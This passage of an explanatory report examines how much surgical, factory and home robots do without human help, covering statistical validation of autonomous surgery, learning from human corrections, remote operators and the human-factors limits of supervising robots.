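chance of 8 out of 8 = p⁸

A robot with a true success rate of 90% would manage this 43% of the time. With a rate of 75% it would do so 10% of the time. The exact 95% interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty, includes every rate for which the result would not be too surprising. Its lower end is the rate at which eight out of eight would happen only 2.5% of the time:

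p⁸ = 0.025, so p = 0.63

The robot could therefore still fail on more than one gallbladder in three. But the experiment rules out a very unreliable robot, which was worth establishing for a system this new.

Counting tasks instead of organs gives the same result in a form that looks stronger. Eight runs of 17 tasks are 136 successes in a row, which puts the lower limit on the success rate at 97.3% per task. A robot with that success rate would finish all 17 tasks only 63% of the time.

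Rare injuries need far more cases. Surgeons injure the main bile duct in about 0.1% of planned operations, according to Abdallah and colleagues. To show with 95% confidence that a robot does so in fewer than 1 case in 1,000, researchers need enough injury-free cases that a robot with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would be unlikely to produce them:

0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3,000

A useful approximation is to divide three by the rate. Conversely, when no events have occurred, dividing three by the number of patients gives a rough upper limit on the rate. The knee trial found no serious injuries of the listed kinds in 115 patients, so the true rate could still be as high as about 2.6%.

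Even 3,000 cases may not be enough. If one injury occurs, the number needed rises to about 4,700. Even a robot twice as safe as the target, averaging one injury in 2,000 cases, would have a 78% chance of causing at least one in its first 3,000. The cases also have to resemble the patients the robot will treat, so 3,000 operations on healthy pig organs would not be sufficient evidence. If the developers retrain the networks halfway through, it is debatable whether the earlier cases still count.

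Researchers can learn more from fewer cases by counting near misses, such as a clip that closes in the wrong place before anyone has cut. Showing that near misses happen in fewer than 1 case in 50 takes about 150 cases without one. Counting them helps only if they are the kind that lead to injuries.

### General-purpose models in a surgical simulator

SRT-H learned one phase of one operation, whereas vision-language-action models (VLAs) might eventually handle many. *SurgVLA-Bench* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2026) adapted four VLAs to eight simulated surgical tasks and gave each model 50 attempts per task. The table shows the best result for each task.

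| Simulated task | Best success rate | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up gauze | 78% | π0.5 |
| Pick up a needle | 8% | π0.5 and SmolVLA |
| Touch a target with the cautery tool | 76% | OpenVLA |
| Pick up gauze from among similar objects | 36% | π0.5 |
| Pick up a needle from among similar objects | 10% | π0.5 |
| Clip the right part of a vessel | 72% | OpenVLA |
| Pick up an object and put it in a set place | 56% | π0 |
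| Fetch gauze and place it on a bleeding site | 2% | π0 |

No model did well on every task. OpenVLA was the best at clipping and had the highest average over all eight tasks, about 25%, but it failed every attempt at the last two. π0 managed the pick-and-place task but clipped correctly only 6% of the time. All four models failed with the needle because it is thin and curved, and none learned to turn the gripper correctly. They failed even though the simulator simplifies grasping by attaching an object to the gripper once the position and movement meet set conditions, instead of calculating the contact forces.

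These scores reflect the training more than the potential of VLAs. Sun and colleagues had a little over 800 recordings, about 100 per task, whereas the gallbladder dataset has over 1,000 per task. They also adjusted only a small part of each network during retraining, and they trained each model on several tasks at once. When SmolVLA trained on picking up gauze alone, its success rate on that task rose from 0% to 82%. All four models date from 2024 or 2025. But a surgical robot has to do many tasks, so the drop in performance from training on several together is an obstacle. Sun and colleagues consider the most serious limit to be the camera's narrow, often blocked view, which more recordings won't change.

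### Learning to cut bone

Robots have milled bone autonomously for longer than they have done any other surgical task, and existing robots do it by following a fixed plan. *ArthroCut* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a network to generate each movement from the preoperative scans, live video, tracking of the bones and the state of the robot. The network learned from recordings of 21 knee replacements that surgeons had performed with a commercial robot. It outputs commands to move, align or cut, and a filter blocks any that break set rules, such as a command to cut before the saw is aligned.

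They tested it on artificial bone in seven runs of six cuts each, and counted a cut surface as accurate if it was within an average of 1.5 millimetres of the plan. Four of the cuts succeeded in all seven runs and the other two in four runs each, for an average of 86%. A version of the same network without the scans or the live tracking averaged 5%. Adding only the scans raised that to 12%, and adding only the live tracking of the bone and tools raised it to 68%, so most of the improvement came from the tracking.

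The 86% average is the share of cuts that succeeded, not the share of knees, and a patient needs all six surfaces to fit the implant. Two cuts failed three times each, so between one and four of the seven knees had every cut right, depending on whether those failures fell in the same runs. The paper's table lists the failed cuts as the one on the shin bone and one of the angled cuts on the thigh bone, but part of the text lists them as the two angled cuts.

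A fixed plan is easier to check than a learned controller, so a learned controller would need to handle changes that a fixed plan can't to be worth using. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their bench test had no blood, no soft tissue in the way and no living patient. Their system also relies on steady tracking of markers on the bone. They therefore haven't yet shown that it has this advantage over a fixed plan.

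### Holding the camera

Moving the camera is a better task for trying out learned control, because a bad view usually delays the operation rather than injuring the patient. In ordinary keyhole surgery, an assistant holds the camera, often for hours. In *Strategy-Supervised Autonomous Laparoscopic Camera Control via Event-Driven Graph Mining*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on video of 109 gallbladder operations to do this job. Ten times a second, the model chooses whether to move the camera left or right, up or down, and in or out, or to keep it still. A conventional controller then calculates the movement and keeps the camera pivoting at the port. The surgeon can also adjust the view by saying "closer" or "upward".

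The robot and a junior surgeon each controlled the camera in nine trials while other surgeons stitched silicone and pig intestine and cut membranes on pig stomach. With the robot, the instrument tip was 35% closer to its intended place in the picture on average, and the image shook 62% less. The robot did better on both measures in every trial. It was slower to centre a new target, taking 7.7 seconds, because people anticipated where the instrument would go next. Surgeons sometimes had to repeat a spoken command two or three times before the software recognised it.

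Those measures favour the robot somewhat, because the controller is designed to keep the instrument near a chosen point, while a good assistant sometimes deliberately looks away from it, for instance to check for bleeding. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, published in September 2026, uses a comparison that could address this better. The same surgeon operates on a model with an autonomous assistant and with human assistants at three levels of expertise, so the assistant is the main thing that changes.

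### Living animals and patients

Robots trained with machine learning have begun to operate on living animals, but only on a few. One robot removed the appendix in three of four rabbits, a sample so small that the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 19% to 99%. The Chinese University of Hong Kong has announced robotic work in a live animal, but it consisted of several short tasks rather than a whole operation.

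Software is still weak at recognising what is happening in an unfamiliar operation. *Generalized Recognition of Basic Surgical Actions Enables Skill Assessment* tested a network that identifies ten actions, such as clipping and suction, from video. The network detected an average of 92% of the actions in the kinds of operation it was trained on. It detected 82% in lung and liver operations, which were not in its training data, so a robot that relied on it to decide when to move on would miss nearly one action in five in a new kind of operation.

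Robots that work alone on people still follow plans. Shahid and colleagues reviewed 220 studies of learned surgical control published up to March 2026 and found no report of a robot trained by trial and error acting autonomously in a living person. Most of the evidence came from simulators. Only seven studies allowed a direct comparison between a simulator and a real robot, and the success rate on the real robot ranged from 50 percentage points lower to 10 points higher. Fewer than 3% of the applied studies used methods such as explicit safety limits on what the software could learn to do or mathematical checks of its behaviour.

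### Autonomous treatment for strokes

The largest public attempt to go further aims to treat strokes. When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, a specialist can perform a thrombectomy, threading a thin tube through the blood vessels to pull the clot out. It works best within hours. In August 2026, the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, ARPA-H, announced awards of up to $175.3 million over five years for robots that could treat strokes and for tiny robots that move through the body. According to the agency, only about 12% of the Americans who need a thrombectomy get one, and half the population lives more than an hour from an advanced centre. IO+'s *Philips wins up to $33.7M US grant for robotic stroke care* (2026) gives a figure of roughly 335,000 eligible patients a year, which would leave almost 300,000 without the procedure.

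The case for autonomy is stronger for stroke treatment than for gallbladder surgery. A patient with gallstones can usually travel to a surgeon, but ARPA-H estimates that each ten-minute delay in treating a stroke adds 39 days of disability. Treatment by a robot with a somewhat higher complication rate than a specialist's could still be better than no treatment. This argument doesn't apply to hospitals where a specialist is available.

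Four teams are building stroke robots that work through the blood vessels. Siemens Healthineers plans to combine X-ray imaging with software that learns to navigate partly by trial and error. Philips will use imitation learning and a steerable tube driven by fluid. Magnendo's robot moves a magnet outside the body to steer a wire inside it. A fifth team, from the software company Kitware, will build a shared simulator for testing all four robots. Stanford University has a separate award for a tiny magnetic device that breaks up and extracts the clot.

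The fourth stroke robot, from the University of California, San Diego, is meant to make errors less harmful instead of relying on software to avoid them. It grows from the tip like a vine, so it can move through a vessel without pushing a stiff tool along the wall. Elliot Hawkes, an engineer on the team, said in The Current's *Brain Surgery by Autonomous Robot?* (2026) that a fairly rigid tool steered the wrong way could puncture the vessel and leave the patient worse off. He didn't think it was feasible to train a robot to match a surgeon's skill with existing tools in about five years. A soft robot should do less harm if it takes a wrong turn, but it can still fail to reach the clot or take too long.

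Most of the funding depends on results. The teams must demonstrate autonomous functions on a bench or in a biological model after 24 months, and fully autonomous procedures in realistic models, animals or human cadavers after 60 months. The programme could therefore meet its final goal without treating a living patient. ARPA-H wants robots that can perform entire procedures "without direct human input", while IO+ reports that Philips is designing its system to work under expert clinical supervision.

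## How much do dexterous general-purpose robots do without a human operator?

General-purpose robots can fold laundry, make coffee and load car parts with nobody at the controls, but people usually help in ways that a video doesn't show. Operators demonstrate the task beforehand, correct the robot while it practises and take over when it gets stuck. Someone also has to put the objects back after each attempt and record whether it succeeded. A success rate alone therefore doesn't show how much of the work the robot did.

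### Demonstrating, correcting and taking over

Most of these robots first learn by imitating teleoperated demonstrations, which are hard to record well. Sha and colleagues describe teleoperation of fine work as slow and unreliable even for experienced operators, who work with a limited view, a delay and a robot hand that doesn't move like their own. A policy trained only by imitation will copy the operators' hesitations as well as their skill.

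Operators make corrections later, while the robot attempts the task itself. An operator sees the gripper miss a sleeve, takes control, grasps the sleeve and returns control to the robot. A remote operator who rescues a stuck robot does much the same thing, but to finish the job rather than to train the robot. A company can use one takeover for both purposes if it keeps the recording for training.

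Human takeovers can make a weak policy look strong. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, a pretrained model nearly always failed alone. When a person could take over with a gamepad, 77.4% of attempts succeeded, but the person was in control 44% of the time.

### Learning from corrections

A robot that has only seen good demonstrations doesn't know what to do after a mistake. Suppose a task takes 100 decisions, and the robot has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each one as long as the situation is familiar. If it never recovers from its first mistake, the average number of wrong decisions per attempt is about:

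0.001 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) ≈ 5

If the robot has learned to recover at the next decision, the average is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. Doubling the task's length roughly quadruples the first figure but only doubles the second.

The standard remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced in 2011. The robot runs its own policy, and an expert then labels the situations it got into with the action they would have taken. This is awkward for a robot arm, because people find it hard to name the right movement for a recorded image. In the human-gated version, from 2019, the expert takes control instead:

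1. Operators record demonstrations, and engineers train a first policy on them.
2. The robot attempts the task with that policy while an operator watches.
3. When the operator sees a mistake, they take control, bring the robot back to a good position and let go.
4. Engineers add the operator's part of the recording to the demonstrations and train a new policy.
5. The robot tries again with the new policy, and the cycle repeats.

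The recordings now cover the mistakes this robot actually makes. Researchers also recorded recoveries for the gallbladder robot SRT-H, but partly by putting it into bad positions they had chosen, which requires guessing where it will fail.

Human-gated DAgger does not train the robot on the parts of a task it did alone, and it treats the operator's actions as correct. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a model for desktop tasks that trains on a correction only if the whole attempt succeeded. This filter removes corrections that failed to rescue the attempt, but it keeps clumsy ones that succeeded.

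### Learning from good and bad attempts

Physical Intelligence, the company behind the π0 model, developed RECAP, a method that also uses the robot's unaided attempts, including failures (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π\*0.6*). The researchers start with a vision-language-action model (VLA) trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then train it further on demonstrations of the specific task. The robot then practises, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. An expert watches some attempts and steps in when necessary.

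A second network learns from all these recordings to predict how many steps remain until the task is finished, with a large penalty if the attempt is heading for failure. The predictions make it possible to score each short stretch of movement, by a quantity called the advantage:

advantage = steps left before − steps taken − steps left after

Suppose the network predicts that a half-folded shirt needs 60 more steps. The robot takes 10 steps, and the prediction drops to 40. The advantage is 60 − 10 − 40 = 10, so the robot made more progress than expected. If the robot had dropped the sleeve and the prediction had risen to 75, the advantage would be 60 − 10 − 75 = −25.

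The software marks each movement as positive or negative, depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task. It then trains the VLA on all the movements, with the mark as an extra text input. When the robot is deployed, engineers set that input to "positive", so the model produces movements like those marked positive in training. The robot can then practise again with the improved model.

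The method marks every human correction as positive, whatever its advantage. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but they acknowledge that experts can't guarantee consistent quality and that taking over disrupts the task. They think corrections are useful for fixing large mistakes, while the robot's own practice is better for details such as speed. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the method to a humanoid for shops and also treats every correction as a good example. That assumption is fairly safe for stacking shelves, but in surgery it would train the robot to copy even a hurried correction near the bile duct.

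### How well do the trained robots work?

Amin and colleagues tested their model on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except folding varied laundry, where they measured success on one of the hardest items, a button-up shirt. Practice more than doubled successes per hour on varied laundry and espresso, and cut failures by about half.

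The robots could also improve without corrections. For T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 uncorrected attempts in each of two rounds. Success rose above 90% after the first round, and the number of garments folded per hour rose by 50% overall. In another experiment, after two rounds of 600 uncorrected attempts, the robot folded a shirt with its collar facing up 97% of the time. For boxes, each round combined 600 unaided attempts with 360 in which an expert intervened. Output fell after the first round but was twice its starting level after the second. Because the box training used both kinds of attempt, these results can't show how much the corrections contributed.

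Physical Intelligence also describes longer runs in which one robot made espresso for 13 hours, another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and others assembled boxes for use in a factory. These runs are encouraging but are weaker evidence than the measured tests. Even the tests measured success rate and successes per hour, not interventions per hour. In the box test, the company allowed up to 10 minutes per box, and most failures came from running out of time. A person could presumably fold, label and stack a box much faster.

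*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce the need for experts by having up to 96 robots learn together. The robots first learned from demonstrations and from corrections by humans who decided when to step in, then only from their own attempts. When a robot failed, the software took about three seconds of the recording from just before the attempt ended and searched the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. It usually kept the ten closest matches and gave them more weight in training. For example, a robot that dropped a phone while packing it would learn from robots that had been in nearly the same position and hadn't dropped the phone.

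Success at packing phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, and final success rates across all five tasks ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%. The team tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had supplied no training data, which makes it less likely that the policy had merely adapted to particular machines. The phone-packing policy succeeded in 118 of 120 trials, so its true failure rate could be as high as about 6%.

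People still reset the scene and labelled each attempt, so the fleet did not run by itself. During the 96-robot run, a robot or its software had a fault every 22 minutes on average, or about once every 35 hours per robot. The robots lost only 1.3% of their time to these faults.

### Humanoids in factories

The longest records of humanoids at work come from factories, and they are mostly company figures rather than published tests. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about a dozen humanoids that load parts at a wheel-bearing factory. The robots, Kuavo models made by the Chinese company Leju Robotics, handled more than 60,000 parts in a year, with a success rate above 98%. They needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily.

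The robots take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 seconds for a skilled worker. Fixed robot arms can take as little as 10 seconds. The case for humanoids is that small manufacturers often change what they make, and a fixed arm needs adapting each time.

City News Service gives about 1,000 hours of running time. If that is the total for all the robots, which fits the number of parts, each robot worked for only about two working weeks in the year. The success rate also allows a rough estimate of how often the robots might need help:

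interventions per hour = attempts per hour × share of attempts that need help

At 35 to 40 seconds per part, a robot makes 90 to 103 attempts an hour. A failure rate of 2% would mean about two failures per robot per hour. If twelve robots ran at full speed, the workshop would have a failure every two or three minutes. Workers might intervene less often than this, because a robot may be able to retry a failed grasp, or more often, if they step in before a failure happens or straighten parts beforehand.

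At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, the humanoid Figure 02, from the American company Figure, placed sheet-metal parts for 11 months. It loaded 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours, about one every 50 seconds, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*. It did one job in an area prepared for it, while people nearby switched between tasks and dealt with anything unusual. According to the report, carmakers publish almost no direct speed comparisons between humanoids and people, so the BMW results are mainly evidence of endurance.

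The table puts these results beside the published tests. "None given" means that the source reports no such figure.

| Source | Kind of evidence | Task | Success | Time | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues | Company's own test | Fold and label a box | About 90% for each step | Limit of 10 minutes, including stacking | None given per hour |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Research test | Pack a phone | 98.3% | n/a | Labels and resets during training |
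| Zhou and colleagues | Research test | Stack cups, remove a pen | 77.4% with takeover | 38 seconds | In control 44% of the time |
| City News Service | News report | Load bearing parts | Above 98% | 35 to 40 seconds (person: 15) | None given |
| Centrum.cz | News report | Load sheet metal | None given | About 50 seconds per part | None given |

The success rates are not comparable across rows, because packing a phone and loading a bearing differ in difficulty and each team defines failure differently. Only Zhou and colleagues report how much of the time a person was in control, and their figures come from a user study in an office rather than from a robot doing a real job.

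A new measure from AGIBOT, a Chinese humanoid maker, partly fills this gap. It multiplies the number of active robots by their autonomous working hours and by their output relative to a benchmark for the task, according to PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*. Ten robots that each worked autonomously for eight hours at 40% of the benchmark speed, roughly Kuavo's speed relative to a skilled worker, would score 10 × 8 × 0.4 = 32 hours.

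This formula is better than counting robots shipped, but it doesn't subtract the time people spend helping. If two workers had to stand by for the whole eight hours, their time would offset 16 of those 32 hours. If a robot needed 10 seconds of help every few minutes, the formula would still count nearly all its hours as autonomous, even though someone would have to stay nearby all day.

Carmakers nevertheless plan to use more humanoids. Centrum.cz reports that Renault wants ten operating by the end of 2026 and 350 a year later, although it considers human dexterity irreplaceable. Hyundai plans to put Boston Dynamics' Atlas to work from 2028. Sellers (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that humanoid shipments quadrupled this year and that Tesla has announced its own production, but that most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms. Shipments are therefore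 a poor measure of how much work humanoids do.

### Humanoids at the operating table

A humanoid robot can also do skilled work with no autonomy in the task. In a study published in *Nature* on 8 July 2026, surgeons at the University of California San Diego used humanoids to remove gallbladders from two live pigs, with a person controlling the surgical movements throughout. The study tested whether a general-purpose robot could hold and move instruments well enough for surgery, not whether software could decide what to do with them.

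The case for using a humanoid is mainly about size and access. According to UC San Diego, the robot weighs 60 pounds (27 kilograms) and a specialised surgical system weighs about 1,800 pounds (820 kilograms). Hospitals often have to refit an operating room for such a system, whereas the humanoid stands where a human assistant would. Shanglei Liu, one of the surgeons, told ABC News that he could imagine using it on a ship or in a village (*Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time*, 2026).

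The surgeon also needed help to keep the robot working. The team had to stop and recalibrate the robots several times during the operations, so they took much longer than they would have with an established system. The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time* reports that the robot's short reach also restricted the operators. In practice drills, both trainees and experienced surgeons were faster with a standard surgical robot. Liu expects the times to improve and notes that the first robotic keyhole operation took six hours, compared with 30 minutes now.

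He also described the humanoid as just as precise as a teleoperated surgical robot, but in the team's own circle-drawing test, its error was about ten times that of calibrated surgical robots. The surgeon compensated for such errors, but the operations were on healthy pigs, with a surgical team standing by. A village without a surgical team would have nobody to recalibrate the robot or place the clips by hand, as the San Diego team did.

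In the longer term, the engineers want the robot to work as an autonomous assistant. UC San Diego suggests that it could fetch tools during an operation and clean the room afterwards. Those jobs would be a more sensible start for autonomy than surgery, because a dropped tool rarely injures the patient and because the jobs would draw on the kind of training that general-purpose robots already get in factories and homes.

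### Remote operators in the home

Homes are harder for robots than factories because nobody has arranged them for the robot. Zhou and colleagues found in simulation that a pretrained model succeeded less often the further they moved an object from its position in training. A factory can use a tray to fix a part's position, but people leave cups in different places around a home. A home robot will therefore probably need help more often, usually from someone outside the home.

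When the robotics company 1X opened orders for its NEO home humanoid in October 2025, it offered remote help with chores the robot couldn't yet do. An employee would control the robot and see the home through its cameras, and the session would also help train the robot. According to 1X, operators would connect only with the owner's permission, and owners could put parts of the home off limits and have people blurred in the video.

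Requiring the owner's permission for each operator session is a good safeguard for a chore that can wait, such as folding laundry. It works less well if the robot gets stuck holding a pan over a hot stove while the owner is out. The owner could give permission in advance for emergencies, but wouldn't know when an operator would look in or what the cameras would show. If the owner instead refused all unplanned access, the robot would need a safe way to stop and wait, but it may have gotten stuck because it couldn't put down the pan and turn off the stove by itself.

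Strangers might also see into the home through recordings. The fleet of 96 robots sent its camera images to computers in the cloud, which calculated the robots' movements, and people judged whether each attempt had succeeded. If a company trained home robots in the same way, someone might watch a recording of a kitchen where no operator had ever taken control. An owner who agrees to remote help has not clearly agreed to that. Consent would be clearer if companies asked separately about live control, review of recordings and use of recordings for training, and let owners accept the first without the others.

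The owner also can't consent for everyone. Children, guests and cleaners may not know that the robot has cameras, let alone that an operator is using them. A light that shows when someone has connected would help people in the room, but it wouldn't stop someone from watching recordings later. Blurring gives more protection, though it may not hide a letter on the table, and it can make it harder for the operator to have the robot hand something to a person.

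The cost of remote help depends on how many robots one operator can look after. If a robot needs help twice an hour for three minutes each time, it takes up six minutes of an operator's time per hour. The most that one operator could handle is:

60 ÷ (2 × 3) = 10 robots

In practice the number would have to be lower, because more than one robot can need help at once. With five such robots, each needs help about 10% of the time. While the operator is helping one, the chance that at least one of the other four also needs help is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. That is tolerable if the robots are folding towels, but not if one is holding a pan over a stove. At the 44% that Zhou and colleagues measured, one person could help two robots at most, and only if they never needed help at the same time.

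This calculation assumes that each robot detects when it is stuck and calls for help. If it can't, an operator has to watch its cameras continuously, so each operator can handle far fewer robots and the owner has far less privacy. A robot that recognises its own failures would therefore be cheaper to run, and strangers would need to see into the home less often, even if it failed at the same rate.

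## What goes wrong when a person supervises the robot or takes over?

An operator who watches a robot continuously can still miss the moment when it needs help. Psychologists noticed this problem decades ago in industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation can make the work left to people harder, because designers automate what they know how to automate and leave people the rest, often the rare and difficult cases.

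Suppose a robot clips and cuts the cystic duct correctly in 999 of 1,000 operations, and a surgeon watches for the one that goes wrong. The surgeon used to place clips in every operation and now does so only in that one, when the anatomy is unusual or the robot has failed. Bainbridge points out that physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator may now be inexperienced. But something has usually already gone wrong when the surgeon takes over, so the surgeon then needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

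People who control a process by hand keep a mental picture of its current state. Plant operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture. A surgeon who suddenly has to take over from a robot must rely on whatever they noticed while watching. That may not be much, because according to Bainbridge, after about half an hour even a highly motivated person can't keep paying attention to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working.

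Bainbridge relies on earlier studies rather than an experiment of her own, and her points don't all apply equally to surgery. The AquaBeam robot cuts prostate tissue for about four minutes, so its supervisor is unlikely to reach the half-hour limit on attention. Someone who watches factory or home robots for a whole shift will reach it. Loss of practice is a bigger worry for surgeons because it builds up over many operations, even short ones.

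### Losing track of the operation

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them, which *Situation Awareness at Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (2020) divides into perceiving the surroundings, understanding the situation and predicting what will happen next. A surgeon might see that the clip applier has closed on a tube, realise that the tube is the main bile duct, and foresee that the robot is about to cut it. Someone who looks up from another task may see the applier at once but need longer to recognise the duct and foresee the cut.

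*Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) tested what would happen if an automatic bolt driver failed. An operator tightened bolts by teleoperation, using a control device that reproduced the forces, and succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. In the other trial, the robot collided with itself and the operator didn't notice, although the screen showed the robot's whole posture. The operator was presumably concentrating on the bolt. One failure is too few to show how often this happens, but more information on the screen would probably not have prevented it.

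Software that protects the patient can also reduce the operator's awareness. In a simulated ear operation, medical students and newly qualified doctors caused no injuries when software stopped the drill near nerves and vessels, but they described the anatomy less accurately than when they drilled unaided. The loss was limited, since they judged the drill's position equally well with and without the software.

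### Not knowing who has control

In mode confusion, a person acts as if the machine were in a different mode from the one it is in. Even a surgeon who follows the anatomy perfectly can make this mistake. After the robot places a clip, for example, the surgeon may think the software is still holding the gallbladder when it has already returned control. Some of Dragan and Srinivasa's students made the opposite mistake, following the robot's motion without realising that it had taken over.

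*A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) cites a Swedish study of 15 factory robot accidents in which a common cause was "pushing the wrong controls". Some of those people may have been mistaken about the robot's mode, while others may have just hit the wrong button, so the study doesn't measure how common mode confusion is. To measure it in surgery, researchers would have to record both who was in control and who the surgeon thought was in control.

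### Trusting the robot too much

Overtrust means relying on a robot more than its reliability justifies. It can be hard to tell from reasonable trust, because a good supervisor also lets a reliable robot continue through movements that look slightly odd. Helander and colleagues model the decision with signal detection theory, which describes how people choose when the evidence is uncertain. In simplified form, the supervisor should stop the robot when the evidence of danger exceeds a threshold:

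threshold = (safe movements ÷ dangerous movements) × (cost of a needless stop ÷ cost of a missed danger)

Evidence here means how many times more likely the movement would be to look this way if it were dangerous than if it were safe. Suppose one movement in 1,000 is dangerous, and missing it is 100 times as bad as a needless stop. The threshold for stopping the robot is then 999 ÷ 100, or about 10. A surgeon who overtrusts the robot, believing that only one movement in 10,000 is dangerous, will wait until the evidence reaches about 100. Pressure to finish quickly also raises the threshold because it makes a needless stop seem worse.

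The formula also means that even a supervisor with perfectly accurate beliefs about a robot should intervene less readily as it improves, so the remaining errors have to look more alarming before the supervisor stops them.

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people watched a robot that was going to fail and decided when to step in. Experienced and intermediate users intervened later than novices, closer to the point of failure. They knew how the robot behaved and gave it more time to recover, while novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stalling near a wall. Waiting saves effort if the robot recovers, so it isn't necessarily overtrust. But it leaves less time to act if the robot doesn't recover, and a supervisor has much less time when a blade is near a bile duct than when a robot is stuck at a wall.

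### Losing skill

The most direct evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before the centres introduced it with those also done without it in the three months after.

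*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that found no other direct evidence of this kind, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Two of the researchers, quoted in The Hospitalist, say that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and that detection fell for most of them.

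However, the study was not randomised, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have changed for other reasons over the six months. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using the software. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is a less well-established measure than the adenoma rate.

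| Doctors | Before | With software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse afterwards. But the trial can't rule out a moderate loss among the experienced doctors, because their confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

The two studies also tested doctors at different times, the Polish doctors while they were still using the software for some of their colonoscopies and the Norwegian doctors after they had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. They mention an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when the software was on, and a habit like that could fade after doctors stop using the software. This is only partly reassuring for surgery, because surgeons have to take over from a robot while they are still using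 it routinely, as the Polish doctors were with their software.

Learning with software may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with detection software scored better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than doctors trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result.

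All these studies concern finding things in a camera image. They are relevant to gallbladder surgery, where most bile duct injuries begin with a visual error, but they are weak evidence about whether surgeons would forget how to clip or sew.

### How far does the instrument travel?

Even an alert and skilled supervisor needs time to respond. The distance the instrument covers in the meantime is:

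distance = speed × (supervisor's response time + robot's stopping time)

For example, if a supervisor needs 1 second to trigger a stop, an instrument moving at 10 millimetres per second travels 10 millimetres in that time, even if the robot itself then stops instantly. If the main bile duct is 2 millimetres away, the instrument can safely move at no more than 2 millimetres per second.

Researchers have measured how quickly people stop an industrial robot when it moves wrongly. Helander and colleagues describe an experiment in which people pressed a button to raise a robot arm and it moved towards them instead. They hit the stop button after 0.53 seconds on average, and a response two standard deviations slower than average took 1.42 seconds. In a pilot experiment by Helander's group, nine men watched an arm move back and forth, knowing that it would sometimes go too far. They took about 0.25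 to 0.4 seconds to stop it.

| Response | Time | Travel at 10 mm/s | Highest speed for a 2 mm margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 1 s | 10 mm | 2 mm/s |
| Expecting an overrun | 0.25 to 0.4 s | 2.5 to 4 mm | 5 to 8 mm/s |
| Unexpected movement, average | 0.53 s | 5.3 mm | 3.8 mm/s |
| Unexpected movement, slow response | 1.42 s | 14.2 mm | 1.4 mm/s |

A designer should base the speed limit on the slow response, because a limit based on the average would fail whenever the supervisor took longer. At 10 millimetres per second, even the fastest response is too late, since the instrument travels 2 millimetres in 0.2 seconds.

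Response times in surgery would probably be longer than these. The men in the pilot experiment had little to do except wait for an overrun, and they responded fastest when the arm moved fastest, because a fast overrun is easier to see. Cutting the arm's speed from 45 to 15 centimetres per second therefore reduced the average overrun only from 10.9 to 6 centimetres. Surgical instruments move far more slowly, so a supervisor might take longer to notice that one had gone too far. In remote surgery, latency adds to the response time.

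Industrial robots can move faster because people keep further away. In *A study of human performance*, Beauchamp (1989) recommended a limit of 17 centimetres per second for work near certain robots, instead of the American standard's 25. He assumed that nobody would come closer than 20 to 30 centimetres, whereas the surgeon in the example has about a hundredth of that distance.

Taking over the robot requires more time than stopping it. In the bolting experiment, the operator needed between 3 and 10 seconds after stopping the robot to engage the control device. The robot stays still during those seconds, so the travel formula doesn't apply, but in surgery a cut artery would keep bleeding.

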